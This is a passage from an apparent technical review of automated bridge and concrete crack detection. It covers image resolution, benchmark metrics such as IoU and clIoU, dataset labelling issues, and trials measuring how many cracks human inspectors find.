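Rostami and colleagues recommend a resolution of 0.08 mm per pixel or finer for measuring crack width to within 0.1 mm. Their phone had to be within about 30 cm of the wall to achieve that resolution. The example camera in the calculation above, whose pixels each cover 0.000125 radians, would have to be within 64 cm. Li and colleagues' drone photographs, at 0.1–0.2 mm per pixel, are too coarse to meet the recommendation.

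But the last column of the table suggests that this limit may come from the software more than from the photographs. From 30 cm outwards, the mask stayed 20 to 23 pixels wide while the crack shrank from 20 pixels to 5. The largest photographs that Rostami and colleagues took were 5,712 pixels long. Shrinking one to the network's training size of 256 pixels makes each new pixel as wide as about 22 original ones. If the software shrank the test photographs in the same way, the mask could hardly have been thinner. A network that works at a higher resolution might then measure the same crack correctly from further away.

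A second test complicates this explanation. At 20 cm and 0.072 mm per pixel, the software measured ten other cracks at 41 points with a mean error of 7.3%. Where the cracks were 0.5 mm wide, it measured 0.55–0.58 mm, or about 8 pixels, so the mask doesn't have the same minimum width in every set-up.

None of the 41 points was narrower than 0.5 mm, so the advice has not been tested at the 0.2 and 0.3 mm limits that designers use. At 0.08 mm per pixel, a 0.2 mm crack is 2.5 pixels wide, and counting one extra pixel on each side would give a width of 0.36 mm.

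### Laser scans with too few points

Inspections with laser scanners can also miss small cracks. A scanner records a point cloud, which is a set of points on the surface with the strength of the reflected light at each. *A 3D Multimodal Feature for Infrastructure Anomaly Detection* (Jing, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that compares a new scan with an earlier one of the undamaged structure and flags changes in shape or reflection. The method uses surface features designed by hand and needs no training on examples of cracks, so its misses can't be due to a lack of small cracks in a training set.

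One test used a full-scale concrete tunnel ring, which hydraulic jacks loaded in 103 steps until it failed. The cracks ranged from 0.02 mm to several millimetres wide. The scanned points were about 2 mm apart, and the detection program thinned them to about 10 mm apart before searching for damage.

The reflected light didn't reveal even the two main cracks on the inside of the ring. Jing and colleagues attributed this to a scan too coarse for the cracks, and the thinning probably made it worse. The shape of the ring was more useful, because both cracks lay where the lining had bulged inwards. The program could locate them from the bulges, most clearly at the last step, when the damage was severe. It also detected an outward bulge at a crack on the outer side of the lining, which a camera inside a tunnel could not photograph. Small cracks distorted the ring too little to be detected this way.

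The method also missed small cracks in simulated masonry arches, such as ones up to 2 mm wide on the underside and 6 mm on the top. At London Bridge Station in 2013, a real arch developed a crack of about 5 mm, which workers filled with mortar before the next scan. The shape comparison missed it completely, but the reflected light partly showed it because the mortar reflected differently from the surrounding masonry.

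To detect a crack in steel or concrete that hasn't visibly changed shape, a laser scan needs points about as close together as the crack is wide. If the structure has moved, the scan can provide evidence that a photograph can't.

### Blurred photographs with sharp labels

Moving a camera back makes a crack cover fewer pixels and look less like the cracks in the training images. In *Pushing the Envelope of Thin Crack Detection*, Xu, Hatsutani and colleagues (2021) ran an experiment that largely separates these two effects.

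The researchers used 352 photographs of concrete bridges, in which three people had marked the cracks at full resolution. They shrank the photographs by a factor of up to eight and enlarged them back to their original size, which removed fine detail but left the labels unchanged. They trained a network at each level of blur, tested it at every level, and averaged three runs of each combination. The table shows some of the F1 scores, where a factor of 1 means the original photographs.

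| Network | Test factor 1 | Factor 2 | Factor 3 | Factor 4 | Factor 6 | Factor 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on original photographs | 0.905 | 0.894 | 0.843 | 0.774 | 0.641 | 0.548 |
| Trained at the same factor as the test | 0.905 | 0.913 | 0.908 | 0.882 | 0.866 | 0.816 |
| Trained at factor 8 | 0.725 | 0.765 | 0.779 | 0.825 | 0.846 | 0.816 |

The network trained on sharp photographs lost 0.36 when the test photographs were blurred by a factor of 8. Training on equally blurred photographs recovered 0.27 of that, or three quarters, so most of the loss came from the mismatch between training and test photographs. The remaining 0.09 came from detail the blur removed, and perhaps also from training on labels for cracks that were no longer visible.

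The recovery came with weaker performance on the original photographs, where the network trained at factor 8 scored only 0.725. An operator whose camera distance varies would need several networks or one trained on a mixture of resolutions. Xu and colleagues trained each network at only one resolution.

With matched training, shrinking the photographs by a factor of 3 did not lower the F1 score. Xu and colleagues conclude that the camera could be three times as far away without a loss of accuracy. That is probably optimistic, because shrinking a photograph averages out some of the camera's noise, while a photograph taken from further away has the usual noise in every pixel. The F1 score also covers all cracks together, so it could hide losses among the thinnest ones.

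The experiment also suggests a way around missing labels. People can label only the cracks they see, but here they labelled sharp photographs and the network trained on blurred versions, so it learned to mark cracks that a person might have missed in the blurred images. Xu and colleagues call these "super-human labels". The evidence doesn't fully support the name, because the experiment compares the network with people looking at sharp photographs, not blurred ones. An owner could use the same method by photographing some surfaces from close up, having people label those photographs and then shrinking them for training.

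### What the remedies gain and cost

Xu and colleagues tried three further changes. They replaced ordinary pooling with a weighted average that gives the largest value the most weight, so that a faint response isn't completely lost beside a stronger one. They trained a second network to remove short, isolated marks from the output. Finally, they changed the loss function so that errors count for less where the network's estimated uncertainty is high.

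At factor 8, these changes raised the F1 score from 0.816 to 0.829, then to 0.856 and then to 0.874. On the original photographs, where cracks are easier to see, all three together raised it only from 0.905 to 0.907.

Removing short marks is the riskiest of the three, because a real crack that has just started may be short, and a detector may recover only fragments of a longer one. Xu and colleagues reason that most short, isolated marks are false because cracks in concrete rarely form such segments. Their second network uses the overall pattern to keep fragments that line up. An F1 score doesn't show how many real short cracks the network removes.

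Cutting photographs into tiles had a larger effect in *From Full Boards to Tiny Defects* (2026), which tested detectors on images of electronic circuit boards. The detectors missed every small defect when each whole image was shrunk to 640 pixels. With tiles, they found 46% of the small defects in one collection and 100% in another. Shrinking the whole images to 1,280 pixels instead of 640 helped with larger defects, but the detectors still missed every small one. These percentages won't carry over to bridges, because a circuit board has a far more regular surface, but the comparison isolates the harm done by shrinking.

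For cracks in steel box girders, *Deep Learning-Based Fatigue Cracks Detection in Bridge Girders using Feature Pyramid Networks* also recommends splitting large images.

Tiling takes more computing and creates more opportunities for false alarms. *Morphology-Decoupled Segmentation for Multiple Tunnel Defects Under Complex Environments* uses 768-pixel tiles spaced 384 pixels apart, so a photograph of 4,608 by 3,456 pixels needs 88 tiles (11 by 8). If the network raised a false alarm in one tile out of 50, the operator would have to check almost two false alarms per photograph on average, although some would be duplicates from overlapping tiles.

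Shrinking images in a way that preserves cracks avoids most of that extra work. Kompanets and colleagues report that their method for doing this improved a two-stage system for finding and measuring cracks in steel bridges. The method can only preserve detail that the camera recorded.

Another option is to give the network a larger image, but the evidence from Rostami and colleagues is limited. They tested a general-purpose segmentation network on road photographs before training it on cracks. It did best at the largest size, 1,024 pixels a side, but its F1 score was still only 13%. They then trained it only at 256 pixels, so the comparison doesn't show how much accuracy a trained crack detector loses at that size.

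Changing the loss function is easy, but the added false alarms can offset much of the gain. With ordinary cross-entropy, Wuttke and colleagues' network had a recall of 67.5% and a precision of 88.2%. A focal loss that gave crack cells nine times the weight of background cells raised recall to 77.9% and lowered precision to 80.3%. For every 1,000 cracked cells, the network correctly marked about 104 more cells and falsely marked about 101 more.

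Even this comparison is uncertain, because small changes in the weighting sometimes shifted recall by six percentage points or more in no clear direction. This suggests that chance differences between training runs were large. The network with the higher recall still performed badly on tiny cracks.

Kompanets, Duits and colleagues (2025), in *Loss function inversion for improved crack segmentation in steel bridges*, designed a loss function that lets a network train on many image patches without cracks. Together, the extra patches and the new loss significantly reduced false alarms. This could indirectly help with narrow cracks, because an operator with fewer false alarms to check can set a lower decision threshold.

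### Ranking the causes

Low resolution is the cause of missed small cracks with the strongest experimental support. Blurring reduced accuracy even when Xu and colleagues trained the model to handle it, and shrinking whole images caused every small defect on the circuit boards to be missed. The broken masks in the distance experiment and the failed laser scans also suggest that low resolution is a cause, though other factors may have contributed to both.

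The next factor is a mismatch between the training images and the inspection images. The evidence comes from a single study, but it used real bridge photographs, tested every combination of blur and repeated each run. In that study, the mismatch harmed detection about three times as much as the loss of detail did.

The evidence for the role of the loss function is weaker. Changing it clearly shifts the balance between missed cracks and false alarms, but none of these experiments shows a separate benefit for narrow cracks.

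The evidence is weakest for the claims that small cracks are missed because the training data has too few of them or because the labels are coarse. Both explanations are plausible, and both conditions were present in the simulated plates, but no experiment here changed either one on its own.

Once a crack fills a whole pixel, narrowness itself is a weaker explanation for missed cracks than any of these, because the CT experiment is direct evidence against it. An owner who wants a detector to miss fewer hairline cracks should therefore start by moving the camera closer or stopping the software from shrinking the photographs, and then check that the network was trained at a similar resolution.

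## Benchmark scores and what they show about narrow cracks

Anyone choosing a crack detector will mostly find benchmark scores. A benchmark is a public set of photographs with the cracks marked by hand, so that researchers can test different detectors on the same images. Unlike most of the controlled experiments, benchmarks include real cracks in many materials. But researchers usually report a single average over cracks of every width.

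### The datasets

| Dataset | Surfaces | Images |
|---|---|---|
| OmniCrack30k | Asphalt, concrete, masonry, stone, ceramic, steel | 30,017 |
| Crack500 | Road pavement | 499 photographs, often cut into 3,368 pieces |
| DeepCrack | Concrete, stone and others | 537 |
| CrackMap | Roads, with water and oil stains | 120 |
| TUT | Eight settings, from brick and bitumen to metal and underground pipes | 1,408 |
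| PaveCrack1300 | Roads, photographed from a drone | 1,300 |
| Facade390 | Building façades | 390 |

*OmniCrack30k* (Benz and Rodehorst, 2024) merged 20 older datasets, including Crack500 and DeepCrack, and removed duplicates. One earlier collection contained every image of an asphalt dataset called CFD three times, with copies in both the training and test sets, so a detector could be tested on photographs it had been trained on. The TUT dataset comes from *Staircase Cascaded Fusion of Lightweight Local Pattern Recognition and Long-Range Dependencies* (2024). Facade390 is used mainly to test detectors trained on other datasets, as in *Segment Any Crack* (2025).

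Some datasets contain few narrow cracks because of how researchers chose the images. *PaveCrack1300* (Liang, 2026) describes a road dataset in which cracks fill at least 4% of every 512 by 512 pixel image. A single straight crack across the image would have to be about 21 pixels wide to fill that much, so no image shows a lone hairline. Goo, Milidonis and colleagues (2024) merged 13 datasets and kept only images with more than 5,000 crack pixels, to reduce class imbalance. A crack 2 pixels wide would have to be over 2,500 pixels long to reach that count on its own. Even with this selection, their detector, *Hybrid-Segmentor* (2024), had a recall of only 74%, although its accuracy was 97%.

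Benz and Rodehorst list the share of each dataset's pixels that the crack labels cover, and the share that remains when every label is thinned to its centreline. Dividing the first share by the second gives the average labelled width of the cracks, which is about 26 pixels in Crack500, 10 in DeepCrack and 3 in CFD.

Crack widths in pixels can't be converted to millimetres for the public datasets, because these lack uniform camera calibration (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026, *Rapid-Deployment Crack Measurement Based on SAM3 Semantic-Edge Response Decoding*). A 26-pixel crack is about 2 mm wide at 0.08 mm per pixel and 13 mm wide at 0.5 mm per pixel. Even perfect benchmark scores therefore wouldn't show whether a detector finds cracks 0.2 or 0.3 mm wide.

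### The best scores in 2026

In the table below, the highest mean IoU scores on DeepCrack, CrackMap and Crack500 come from *Rethinking Efficient Crack Segmentation with Task-Aligned Structural-Directional Modeling* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), and the highest on TUT comes from Bai and colleagues. The last column shows the best of four other trained networks that Song and colleagues compared.

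| Dataset | Mean IoU | IoU for crack pixels only |
|---|---|---|
| DeepCrack | 92% | 83% |
| TUT | 86% | 70% |
| CrackMap | 83% | 64% |
| Crack500 | 79% | 59% |

Most of the gap between the columns comes from different definitions of IoU. Mean IoU averages the IoU for crack pixels and the IoU for background pixels, and the background IoU is nearly always above 95%. The network MixerCSeg has a mean IoU of 78% on Crack500 according to Liu and colleagues and a crack-only IoU of 59% according to Song and colleagues, which is consistent with a background IoU of about 97%. A detector that marked no cracks on Crack500 would have a mean IoU of about 49%.

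In Song and colleagues' comparison, the best crack-only IoU on OmniCrack30k was 37%. The dataset mixes close-up photographs with cluttered scenes, and its labels follow several conventions.

Small differences between detectors' scores mean little. RINDNet, an older network, has a mean IoU of 78.2% on Crack500 in Bai and colleagues' comparison and 73.8% in Liu and colleagues', presumably because the two groups trained and tested it differently. Liu and colleagues' own network leads the next best on that dataset by 1.2 points, which is less than the 4.4-point gap between RINDNet's two scores.

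Two other common scores, ODS and OIS, are optimistic because their decision thresholds are chosen using the correct answers, which an inspector doesn't have. *Staircase Cascaded Fusion of Lightweight Local Pattern Recognition and Long-Range Dependencies* defines ODS as the score at the best single threshold for the whole dataset, and OIS as the score when each image gets its own best threshold.

### How much a narrow crack counts

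Wide cracks dominate pixel scores in real datasets, as they did in the invented wall photograph. In Crack500, a 100-pixel length of an average crack contains about 2,600 crack pixels, while the same length of a crack 2 pixels wide contains 200.

Merging datasets can give wide cracks even more weight in the score. The 199 Crack500 photographs in the OmniCrack30k test set make up 4% of its images but, judging from Benz and Rodehorst's figures, contain roughly two thirds of its crack pixels. Recall pooled over all the crack pixels in the test set would therefore mostly measure how well a detector fills in wide road cracks. Averaging scores by image, or by dataset as Benz and Rodehorst do, avoids this, but wide cracks still dominate the score within each image.

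IoU has a second problem, which works in the opposite direction. Where narrow cracks are the only ones in an image, tiny errors of position ruin the score. If a detector marks a crack w pixels wide with exactly the right shape but shifted sideways by one pixel, the two regions share w − 1 pixels of every row and together cover w + 1, so

IoU = (w − 1) / (w + 1).

If the mask is centred correctly but one pixel too wide on each side, the IoU is w / (w + 2).

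| True width in pixels | IoU, shifted by one pixel | IoU, one pixel too wide on each side |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| 26 | 0.93 | 0.93 |

*Automatic Classification and Segmentation of Tunnel Cracks Based on Deep Learning* (2025) counts a crack as detected only if its IoU is above 0.5. Under that rule, a 3-pixel-wide crack marked one pixel to the side is a miss, although an engineer would say it had been found.

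A low IoU on narrow cracks is hard to interpret. *Context-CrackNet* (2025) reports a recall of 90% and an IoU of 57% on CFD, where cracks are about 3 pixels wide. A detector that missed a tenth of the total crack length and drew the rest one pixel too wide on each side would have the same recall and an IoU of about 56%. So the modest IoU may come almost entirely from slightly thick masks. It could also come from false alarms elsewhere in the images, and the two scores aren't enough to tell which.

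### Tolerance bands and centrelines

One solution is to tolerate small position errors when scoring. According to *Distribution-aware Noisy-label Crack Segmentation* (2024), researchers generally allow 2 to 5 pixels of error at the edge of a crack because people mark the same crack differently. Its evaluation widens the true label by 3 pixels in every direction before scoring, so a 1-pixel crack becomes a band 7 pixels wide.

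When the label for a 1-pixel crack is widened to a 7-pixel band, a mask anywhere inside the band no longer counts as wrong, but a mask can also be several pixels too wide without penalty. If the program computes the IoU directly against the widened label, an exact 1-pixel mask scores 0.14 because it covers a seventh of the band.

The other repair is to compare centrelines. Benz and Rodehorst thin both the true label and the detector's mask to lines one pixel wide. A point on the true line counts as found if the predicted line passes within a tolerance τ of it, and a point on the predicted line counts as false if no true line lies within τ. Their score, clIoU, is

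found / (found + false + missed),

with all three counted in centreline pixels. A hairline crack then has the same weight as a wide crack of the same length, which makes clIoU much fairer to narrow cracks than ordinary IoU. Short cracks still count for less than long ones.

The result depends heavily on τ. The best detector that Benz and Rodehorst tested, a U-Net variant called nnU-Net, scored as follows on their validation images:

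| Tolerance in pixels | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nnU-Net | 16% | 38% | 49% | 59% | 64% | 68% |
| Mask2Former | 6% | 18% | 30% | 46% | 60% | 69% |

At a tolerance of 16 pixels, Mask2Former, a general-purpose segmentation network, overtakes nnU-Net. Benz and Rodehorst chose 4 pixels as a compromise and call the choice debatable. On a wall photographed at 0.25 mm per pixel, 4 pixels is 1 mm. That tolerance is harmless for finding a crack, but it is several times the width of the cracks that matter most in prestressed concrete.

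A related score, clDice, is the harmonic mean of the share of the predicted centreline that lies inside the true crack region and the share of the true centreline that lies inside the predicted region. Its tolerance therefore varies with the crack's width and is about half of it. If the label is 10 pixels wide, the predicted line can be off by 4 pixels without lowering the score, but if both label and mask are 1 pixel wide, a shift of one pixel gives a score of zero. clDice therefore allows the least position error on the narrowest cracks, which are also the ones IoU scores most unfairly.

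Bai and colleagues report higher clDice than mean IoU on all four datasets, with clDice at 97% on DeepCrack and 84% on Crack500. But the centreline scores, clDice and clIoU, don't measure width. A detector that drew every 0.25 mm crack as a 2 mm band could score perfectly on clIoU. To detect exaggerated widths, *CoRe-SAM3* (2026) also reports the predicted area divided by the true area, where a value above 1 means the masks are too large overall. A detector can still miss cracks and get a value of 1 if false alarms or thick masks elsewhere make up the missing area. *CoRe-SAM3* therefore interprets this ratio alongside precision and recall.

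A detector with a high centreline score can still leave gaps in cracks. One of Liu and colleagues' detectors has an average clDice of 91% but scores only 12% on a stricter measure of whether connected cracks stay connected. Gaps matter in steel because inspectors judge a crack by its length, and one gap in the mask can make a long crack look like two short ones.

### What the labels leave out

All these scores assume that the hand-drawn labels are correct. Some datasets don't record crack width because their annotators drew every crack as a line one pixel wide. In Benz and Rodehorst's list, label area and centreline area are equal, or almost equal, for six of the 24 datasets. Five of the six are in OmniCrack30k and make up about 27% of its images. A detector that correctly fills in a crack 5 pixels wide can't score an IoU above 0.2 against a one-pixel label. The paper on OpenCrack, a 2026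 collection merged from 32 datasets, warns that even a perfect prediction of a 1-pixel crack can score only about 0.48.

Thin cracks are also labelled less reliably, because people have trouble seeing them. In *How Do Label Errors Affect Thin Crack Detection by DNNs*, Xu (2023) notes that little was known about how label errors affect the detectors trained on those labels. To study this, the researchers added artificial errors to the labels, including missing cracks, crack-like marks labelled as cracks, and curves simplified to straight segments.

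Errors in the test labels can make a benchmark rank a worse detector above a better one. Suppose a test set contains 100 hairline cracks and the annotators marked 80 of them. A detector that finds all 100 has a precision of 80%, because the 20 unmarked cracks count as false alarms. A detector that finds only the marked 80 gets perfect precision and recall, even though it misses 20 cracks.

Benchmark scores cannot show that a detector finds more cracks than a person does, because the annotators' marks define what counts as a crack and a detector can at best match them. Showing this would require an independent record of the cracks, such as close-up photographs or a microscope survey of the same surface.

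### Almost no results by width

Reporting recall separately for each crack width would directly show how well detectors find narrow cracks. Wuttke et al. and Barisin et al. sorted their results by crack size, but both used artificial cracks. The 2026 comparisons by Bai, Liu, Song and their colleagues give only averages over all widths.

OpenCrack comes closest to reporting scores by crack width. Its creator split the images into training and test sets with similar mixes of crack widths, so the widths are already recorded. But the published results still give a single average for each detector, though scoring each width band separately would take little extra work.

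In the example images Benz and Rodehorst describe, Mask2Former missed thin cracks, and DeepLabV3, another general-purpose network, did poorly on them. Two specialised crack detectors also missed finer cracks, one of them especially in materials it had not been trained on. nnU-Net marked parts of even the small cracks in ceramic tiles. These examples support the view that narrow cracks are harder to detect, but there are too few to estimate how often a detector misses them.

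Comparing datasets with different average crack widths doesn't show how width affects detection. By clIoU with a tolerance of 4 pixels, nnU-Net scored 89% on CFD, where cracks are about 3 pixels wide, but only 45% on Crack500, where they are about 26 pixels wide. The lower score is more likely due to poorly defined centrelines than to wide cracks being harder to find, since two reasonable centrelines for a broad, ragged crack can lie more than 4 pixels apart. The surroundings also affect scores more than width does. nnU-Net averaged 77% on asphalt and 13% on cluttered photographs of damaged structures.

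### Unfamiliar datasets

A detector usually does worse on a dataset it was not trained on. *CrackSegFlow* (Asadi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) quotes earlier results for one network on DeepCrack and on CrackTree, an asphalt dataset. On DeepCrack, the network's mean IoU was 87% when it was trained on that dataset and 59% when it was trained on CrackTree. On CrackTree, its mean IoU was 80% after training on that dataset and 65% after training on DeepCrack.

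With the background excluded, the first drop is a fall in crack-pixel IoU from roughly 75% to 20%. Label width may explain this fall, because CrackTree's labels are one pixel wide and DeepCrack's average about ten. If the network learned to draw cracks one or two pixels wide, it could have found every crack in DeepCrack and still scored only 10–20%. Mean IoU doesn't distinguish this harmless difference in width from missed cracks.

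Centreline scores show that much of the loss is real. A detector that Benz and Rodehorst had earlier trained on concrete scored 86% on its own dataset but averaged 33% across all 19 test sets. It missed finer cracks especially in unfamiliar materials. Another detector, trained on asphalt, scored 69% on asphalt and 5% on concrete.

The drop in a model's score on a new dataset depends on how similar that dataset is to the training data. Liu and colleagues tested MixerCSeg on the road cracks of CrackMap. Its mean IoU was 61% after training on DeepCrack and 81% after training on Crack500, which also shows roads. Training on CrackMap itself also gave 81%.

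Detectors do worst on photographs taken from much further away. OpenCrack's own detector has an IoU of 54% on close-up images of pavements, walls and bridge decks, but 14% on wide road scenes that include vegetation, sky and vehicles. All the other crack detectors tested on those scenes scored between 9% and 14%. An owner who relies on close-up scores when choosing a detector for a survey vehicle could therefore badly overestimate how well it will work.

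More training data helps only if it resembles the inspection images. Asadi and colleagues generated artificial crack images whose masks matched the target dataset in features such as the share of the image covered by cracks. Adding these images to the training set raised mean IoU on unfamiliar datasets by 13 points on average. But in *Study on segmentation of fine cracks with water seepage on hybrid towers*, a 2025 paper on wind-turbine towers, adding crack images from other sources made the detector worse. An owner can test a detector most safely on a sample of photographs from the structures to be inspected, with the cracks labelled from close up.

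### General-purpose models

Some recent systems start from a general model instead of a network built for cracks. Wallace, Corley and Lwowski (2025), in *InspectVLM*, tested a vision-language model, which takes an image and a question and answers in text. They trained it on about 290,000 drone images of wind turbines, solar farms and buildings. Many of the cracks were barely visible. All of them were on wind turbines, so the results apply only loosely to bridges.

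The model found 20% of the cracks, with a precision of 17%. Faster R-CNN, an older network that draws boxes around objects, found 44%, with a precision of 46%. A box counted as correct only if its intersection over union (IoU) with the true box was at least 0.5. This rule is strict for thin cracks, because the box around a horizontal hairline crack is only a few pixels high, but it applied to both systems.

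Wallace and colleagues identify three patterns of failure:

- When asked yes-or-no questions in fixed wording, the model learned to ignore the picture. From the fourth round of training onwards, it answered yes every time.
- When it was unsure where a crack was, it tended to draw a box over much of the image. Other boxes were misplaced or contained no crack.
- It relied on regular layouts. It located solar panels in neat rows about as well as a specialised network, but found only 49% of scattered rooftop equipment, against 74% for the specialised network.

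Always answering yes is especially dangerous in inspection because it gives a model perfect recall. The test used Florence-2, which has 232 million parameters (the internal numbers set by training). That is tiny by current standards, so the results are weak evidence of what the vision-language models of late 2026 can do.

The July 2026 SAM3 study by Song and colleagues is more favourable to general models. SAM3 marks whatever object a text prompt names, and Song and colleagues prompted it with the single word "crack" without training it on crack images. On DeepCrack, its IoU for crack pixels was 80%, close to the 83% scored by the best trained network in the comparison. On Crack500, its IoU was 44%, against 59% for the best trained network.

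Part of this gap came from SAM3's last step, which turns an internal map of likely crack pixels into final masks. Across six datasets, the internal map covered 83% of the true crack pixels, but the final masks covered only 75%. Song and colleagues therefore worked from the internal map, strengthened it where the image had sharp edges and applied their own threshold. This raised the IoU on Crack500 to 53%. Their method can't recover a crack that is absent from the internal map, and it still missed some low-contrast cracks. Joints, scratches and shadows still caused false alarms.

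They also checked crack measurements in 78 images against experts' hand-drawn outlines. Measuring directly from the internal map reduced the average error in length from 22% to 17%, and in width from 6.1 to 5.5 pixels. The width error includes only places where the software had found the crack to within 5 pixels, so it excludes missed cracks. At 0.25 mm per pixel, 5.5 pixels is about 1.4 mm, more than the entire range of Wisconsin's "moderate" class for ordinary reinforced concrete.

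## How many cracks human inspectors find

Benchmark scores compare a detector's output with cracks that people marked in photographs. To compare the detector with an inspector on a bridge, researchers need a structure whose cracks they already know and inspectors willing to be tested on it. Few such trials exist, and the most thorough one covers fatigue cracks in steel.

### The Purdue trial

For *Probability of Detection Study for Visual Inspection of Steel Bridges* (2019), Campbell, Snyder and colleagues tested 30 working bridge inspectors at Purdue University. The researchers hung short pieces of steel girder 25 feet (7.6 m) up on a frame that imitated a two-span highway bridge. A wooden deck shaded the steel, braces got in the way, and the inspectors worked in safety gear from a lift that bounced. The main test used 147 painted specimens with a total of 70 cracks, each 13 to 137 mm (0.5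 to 5 3/8 inches) long.

The average inspector spent just over four hours on the test and found 46 of the 70 cracks, or about 65%. The best found 60 (86%) and the worst found 22 (31%). Inspectors also reported an average of 90 cracks that didn't exist (range 14 to 268), so only about a third of the average inspector's reports were correct. These false alarms include the "possible cracks" that inspectors noted for further testing, which would cost money on a real bridge.

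Inspectors who raised more false alarms did not find more cracks, so the inspectors must have differed in skill and not only in their threshold for reporting a crack.

Inspectors found 46% of the cracks between 13 and 25 mm long and 91% of those between 127 and 140 mm. On the fitted PoD curve, a50 is 25 mm and a90 is 140 mm, slightly longer than the longest crack in the test. Inspectors varied too much for Campbell and colleagues to calculate a90/95. Three of the 30 inspectors did no better on long cracks than on short ones, which contradicts the model's assumption that detection improves with length. Without those three, a90 falls to 114 mm.

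Wisconsin's 76 mm limit for cracks in bending members is well below a90, the length at which hands-on inspectors find 90% of cracks. They would probably miss more than one in ten of the cracks that are just long enough to need a structural review.

### Length is only part of the explanation

All 30 inspectors missed the same three cracks. Two were at the ends of stiffeners and measured 19 and 44 mm. The third was 83 mm long and ran along the weld of a tapered cover plate, an extra plate that thickens the girder's flange. But 23 of the 30 found the shortest crack in the test, which was 13 mm long and started at a rivet hole.

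Chance can't explain this. If every inspector had an independent 35% chance of missing each crack, the probability that all 30 would miss a particular one would be about 2 in 100 trillion. Some cracks must be hard for everyone to find. Two average inspectors will therefore often miss the same cracks, and together they will find fewer than the 88% they would find if their misses were independent.

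Crack type accounts for some of the difference. The table shows the number of cracks of each type and length in the painted specimens.

| Crack length | In the girder web, from sideways bending | At cover-plate welds | At rivet holes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13–38 mm | 6 | 1 | 17 |
| 38–64 mm | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| 64–89 mm | 6 | 8 | 0 |
| 89–140 mm | 9 | 11 | 0 |

The researchers grew the cracks in the first two columns by loading the steel repeatedly, but they cut the rivet-hole cracks with an electrically charged wire. For cracks of equal length, inspectors were about 16 percentage points more likely to find one at a rivet hole than one of the other two types. Most of the shortest cracks were at rivet holes and none of the longest were, so the overall curve probably makes short cracks at welds look easier to find than they are.

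Most of the inspectors' personal characteristics had very little to do with how many cracks they found. Their eyesight hardly differed. The detection rate was 0.2 percentage points lower for each extra year of experience and about 4 points higher for each extra hour spent on the inspection. It was 16 points higher for each extra inch of crack length.

Inspectors also recorded how long the cracks were, some with a tape measure and some by eye. On the girder specimens, the recorded lengths were 9 mm too short on average, and the errors had a standard deviation of 32 mm. Two inspectors could easily record lengths 40 mm apart for a crack that hadn't changed. This makes any rule that depends on whether a crack has grown since the last inspection less reliable.

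### From the ground and on weathering steel

The first 11 inspectors also examined the frame from the ground, as they might in a routine inspection, seven of them with binoculars. They found 4% of the cracks on average, though the bottom flanges hid some cracks completely. One inspector took over an hour to find five cracks and raised 22 false alarms. The 4% is a fairer comparison than the 65% found from the lift where a drone camera would replace a person standing under the bridge.

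The same 11 people then inspected 16 specimens of weathering steel, which forms a protective layer of rust and needs no paint. These specimens had 18 cracks, and the inspectors found 11% of them on average. Six inspectors found none. Flashlights appeared to help, as inspectors were using one for 20 of their 21 detections.

The 11% is probably too low for a bridge in use. Rust gradually covered the cracks because the specimens carried no load, whereas traffic would keep opening and closing a real crack and expose fresh metal. Campbell and colleagues dropped both tests after the first 11 inspectors.

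The 65% for painted steel may be higher than inspectors achieve in ordinary work. The inspectors knew they were looking for cracks, and they were told to treat every hanging specimen as one whose fracture could bring down the bridge. Cracks were also common in the test, with almost one for every two specimens. Most of the inspectors had seen very few real fatigue cracks in their careers, and it is harder to stay alert for something that almost never appears.

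### Highway bridges in 2001

An earlier trial was closer to a normal inspection. For the FHWA's *Reliability of Visual Inspection for Highway Bridges* (2001), 49 inspectors from 25 state agencies carried out ten tasks on seven bridges. In one task, 44 of them inspected part of the steelwork of a highway bridge in Virginia, nearly all from a lift. The researchers had identified seven crack-like marks at welds, 5 to 30 mm long.

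The inspectors had 304 chances to report one of these marks and did so 12 times, a rate of 3.9%. No more than three people reported any one mark. In another task, 3 of 42 inspectors found a crack-like mark that the researchers had planted in a small weld on a disused bridge, while all 42 noticed that the paint was failing. Graybeal, Phares and Rolander (2002) concluded in *Visual Inspection of Highway Bridges* that, in general, inspectors are likely to notice widespread damage and unlikely to detect local defects such as cracks.

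But the 3.9% is not a reliable miss rate for real cracks. After the trial, the researchers tested the seven marks with dye and with magnetic particles, two standard methods for revealing surface cracks in steel. Neither gave any response, so the marks were probably flaws in the paint or the weld. An inspector who looked at one closely and correctly decided it wasn't a crack would still have counted as missing it.

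Inspectors missed some of the marks because they did not check every weld. The observers noted that only 56% of the inspectors checked more than three quarters of the welds at the bracing plates, where three of the seven marks were. Inspectors had two hours and used 64 minutes on average.

The gap between 3.9% and the 65% at Purdue remains large for marks and cracks of similar length. Inspectors reported the three marks that were 16 to 25 mm long about 3% of the time, while those at Purdue found 46% of the cracks between 13 and 25 mm. Inspectors on the Virginia bridge also raised only about one false alarm each at the welds, compared with 90 each at Purdue. People who know they are being tested on cracks seem to search harder and report much weaker evidence, which is similar to lowering a detector's threshold.

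### Where people look

In *Experimental Study on Inspector Attributes Influencing Crack Detection*, Takeya, Watanabe and colleagues (2025) drew seven cracks, 30 to 76 mm long, on the joints of a steel footbridge in Tokyo. They used red pencil to imitate the rust that often stains a real crack. Sixteen people then had up to 20 minutes each to inspect the bridge while wearing eye-tracking glasses that recorded what they looked at.

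Individual detection rates ranged from 29% to 100%. Five university students with no inspection experience found 71% of the cracks, about the same as the professionals. Three railway researchers who had helped write inspection and design standards averaged 81%, but the groups were so small that the difference could be chance. The researchers were also the most likely to explain a find by how fatigue damages that kind of joint. Most of the others said they came across a crack while looking along the welds, or checked places similar to where they had already found one.

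Location again mattered more than length. Nearly everyone found a 38 mm crack at a joint in the main girder, but only three people found a 30 mm crack at a small plate attached to the underside. The researchers didn't count false alarms, so some people may have scored high by reporting almost anything.

### No equivalent trial for concrete

There seems to be no trial in which many inspectors searched concrete with cracks of known width, so there is no human probability-of-detection (PoD) curve for crack width. Field studies such as *Practical Application of Digital Image Processing in Measuring Concrete Crack Widths* compare a microscope, a gauge card and image processing on cracks that have already been found, so they don't measure how many cracks inspectors find.

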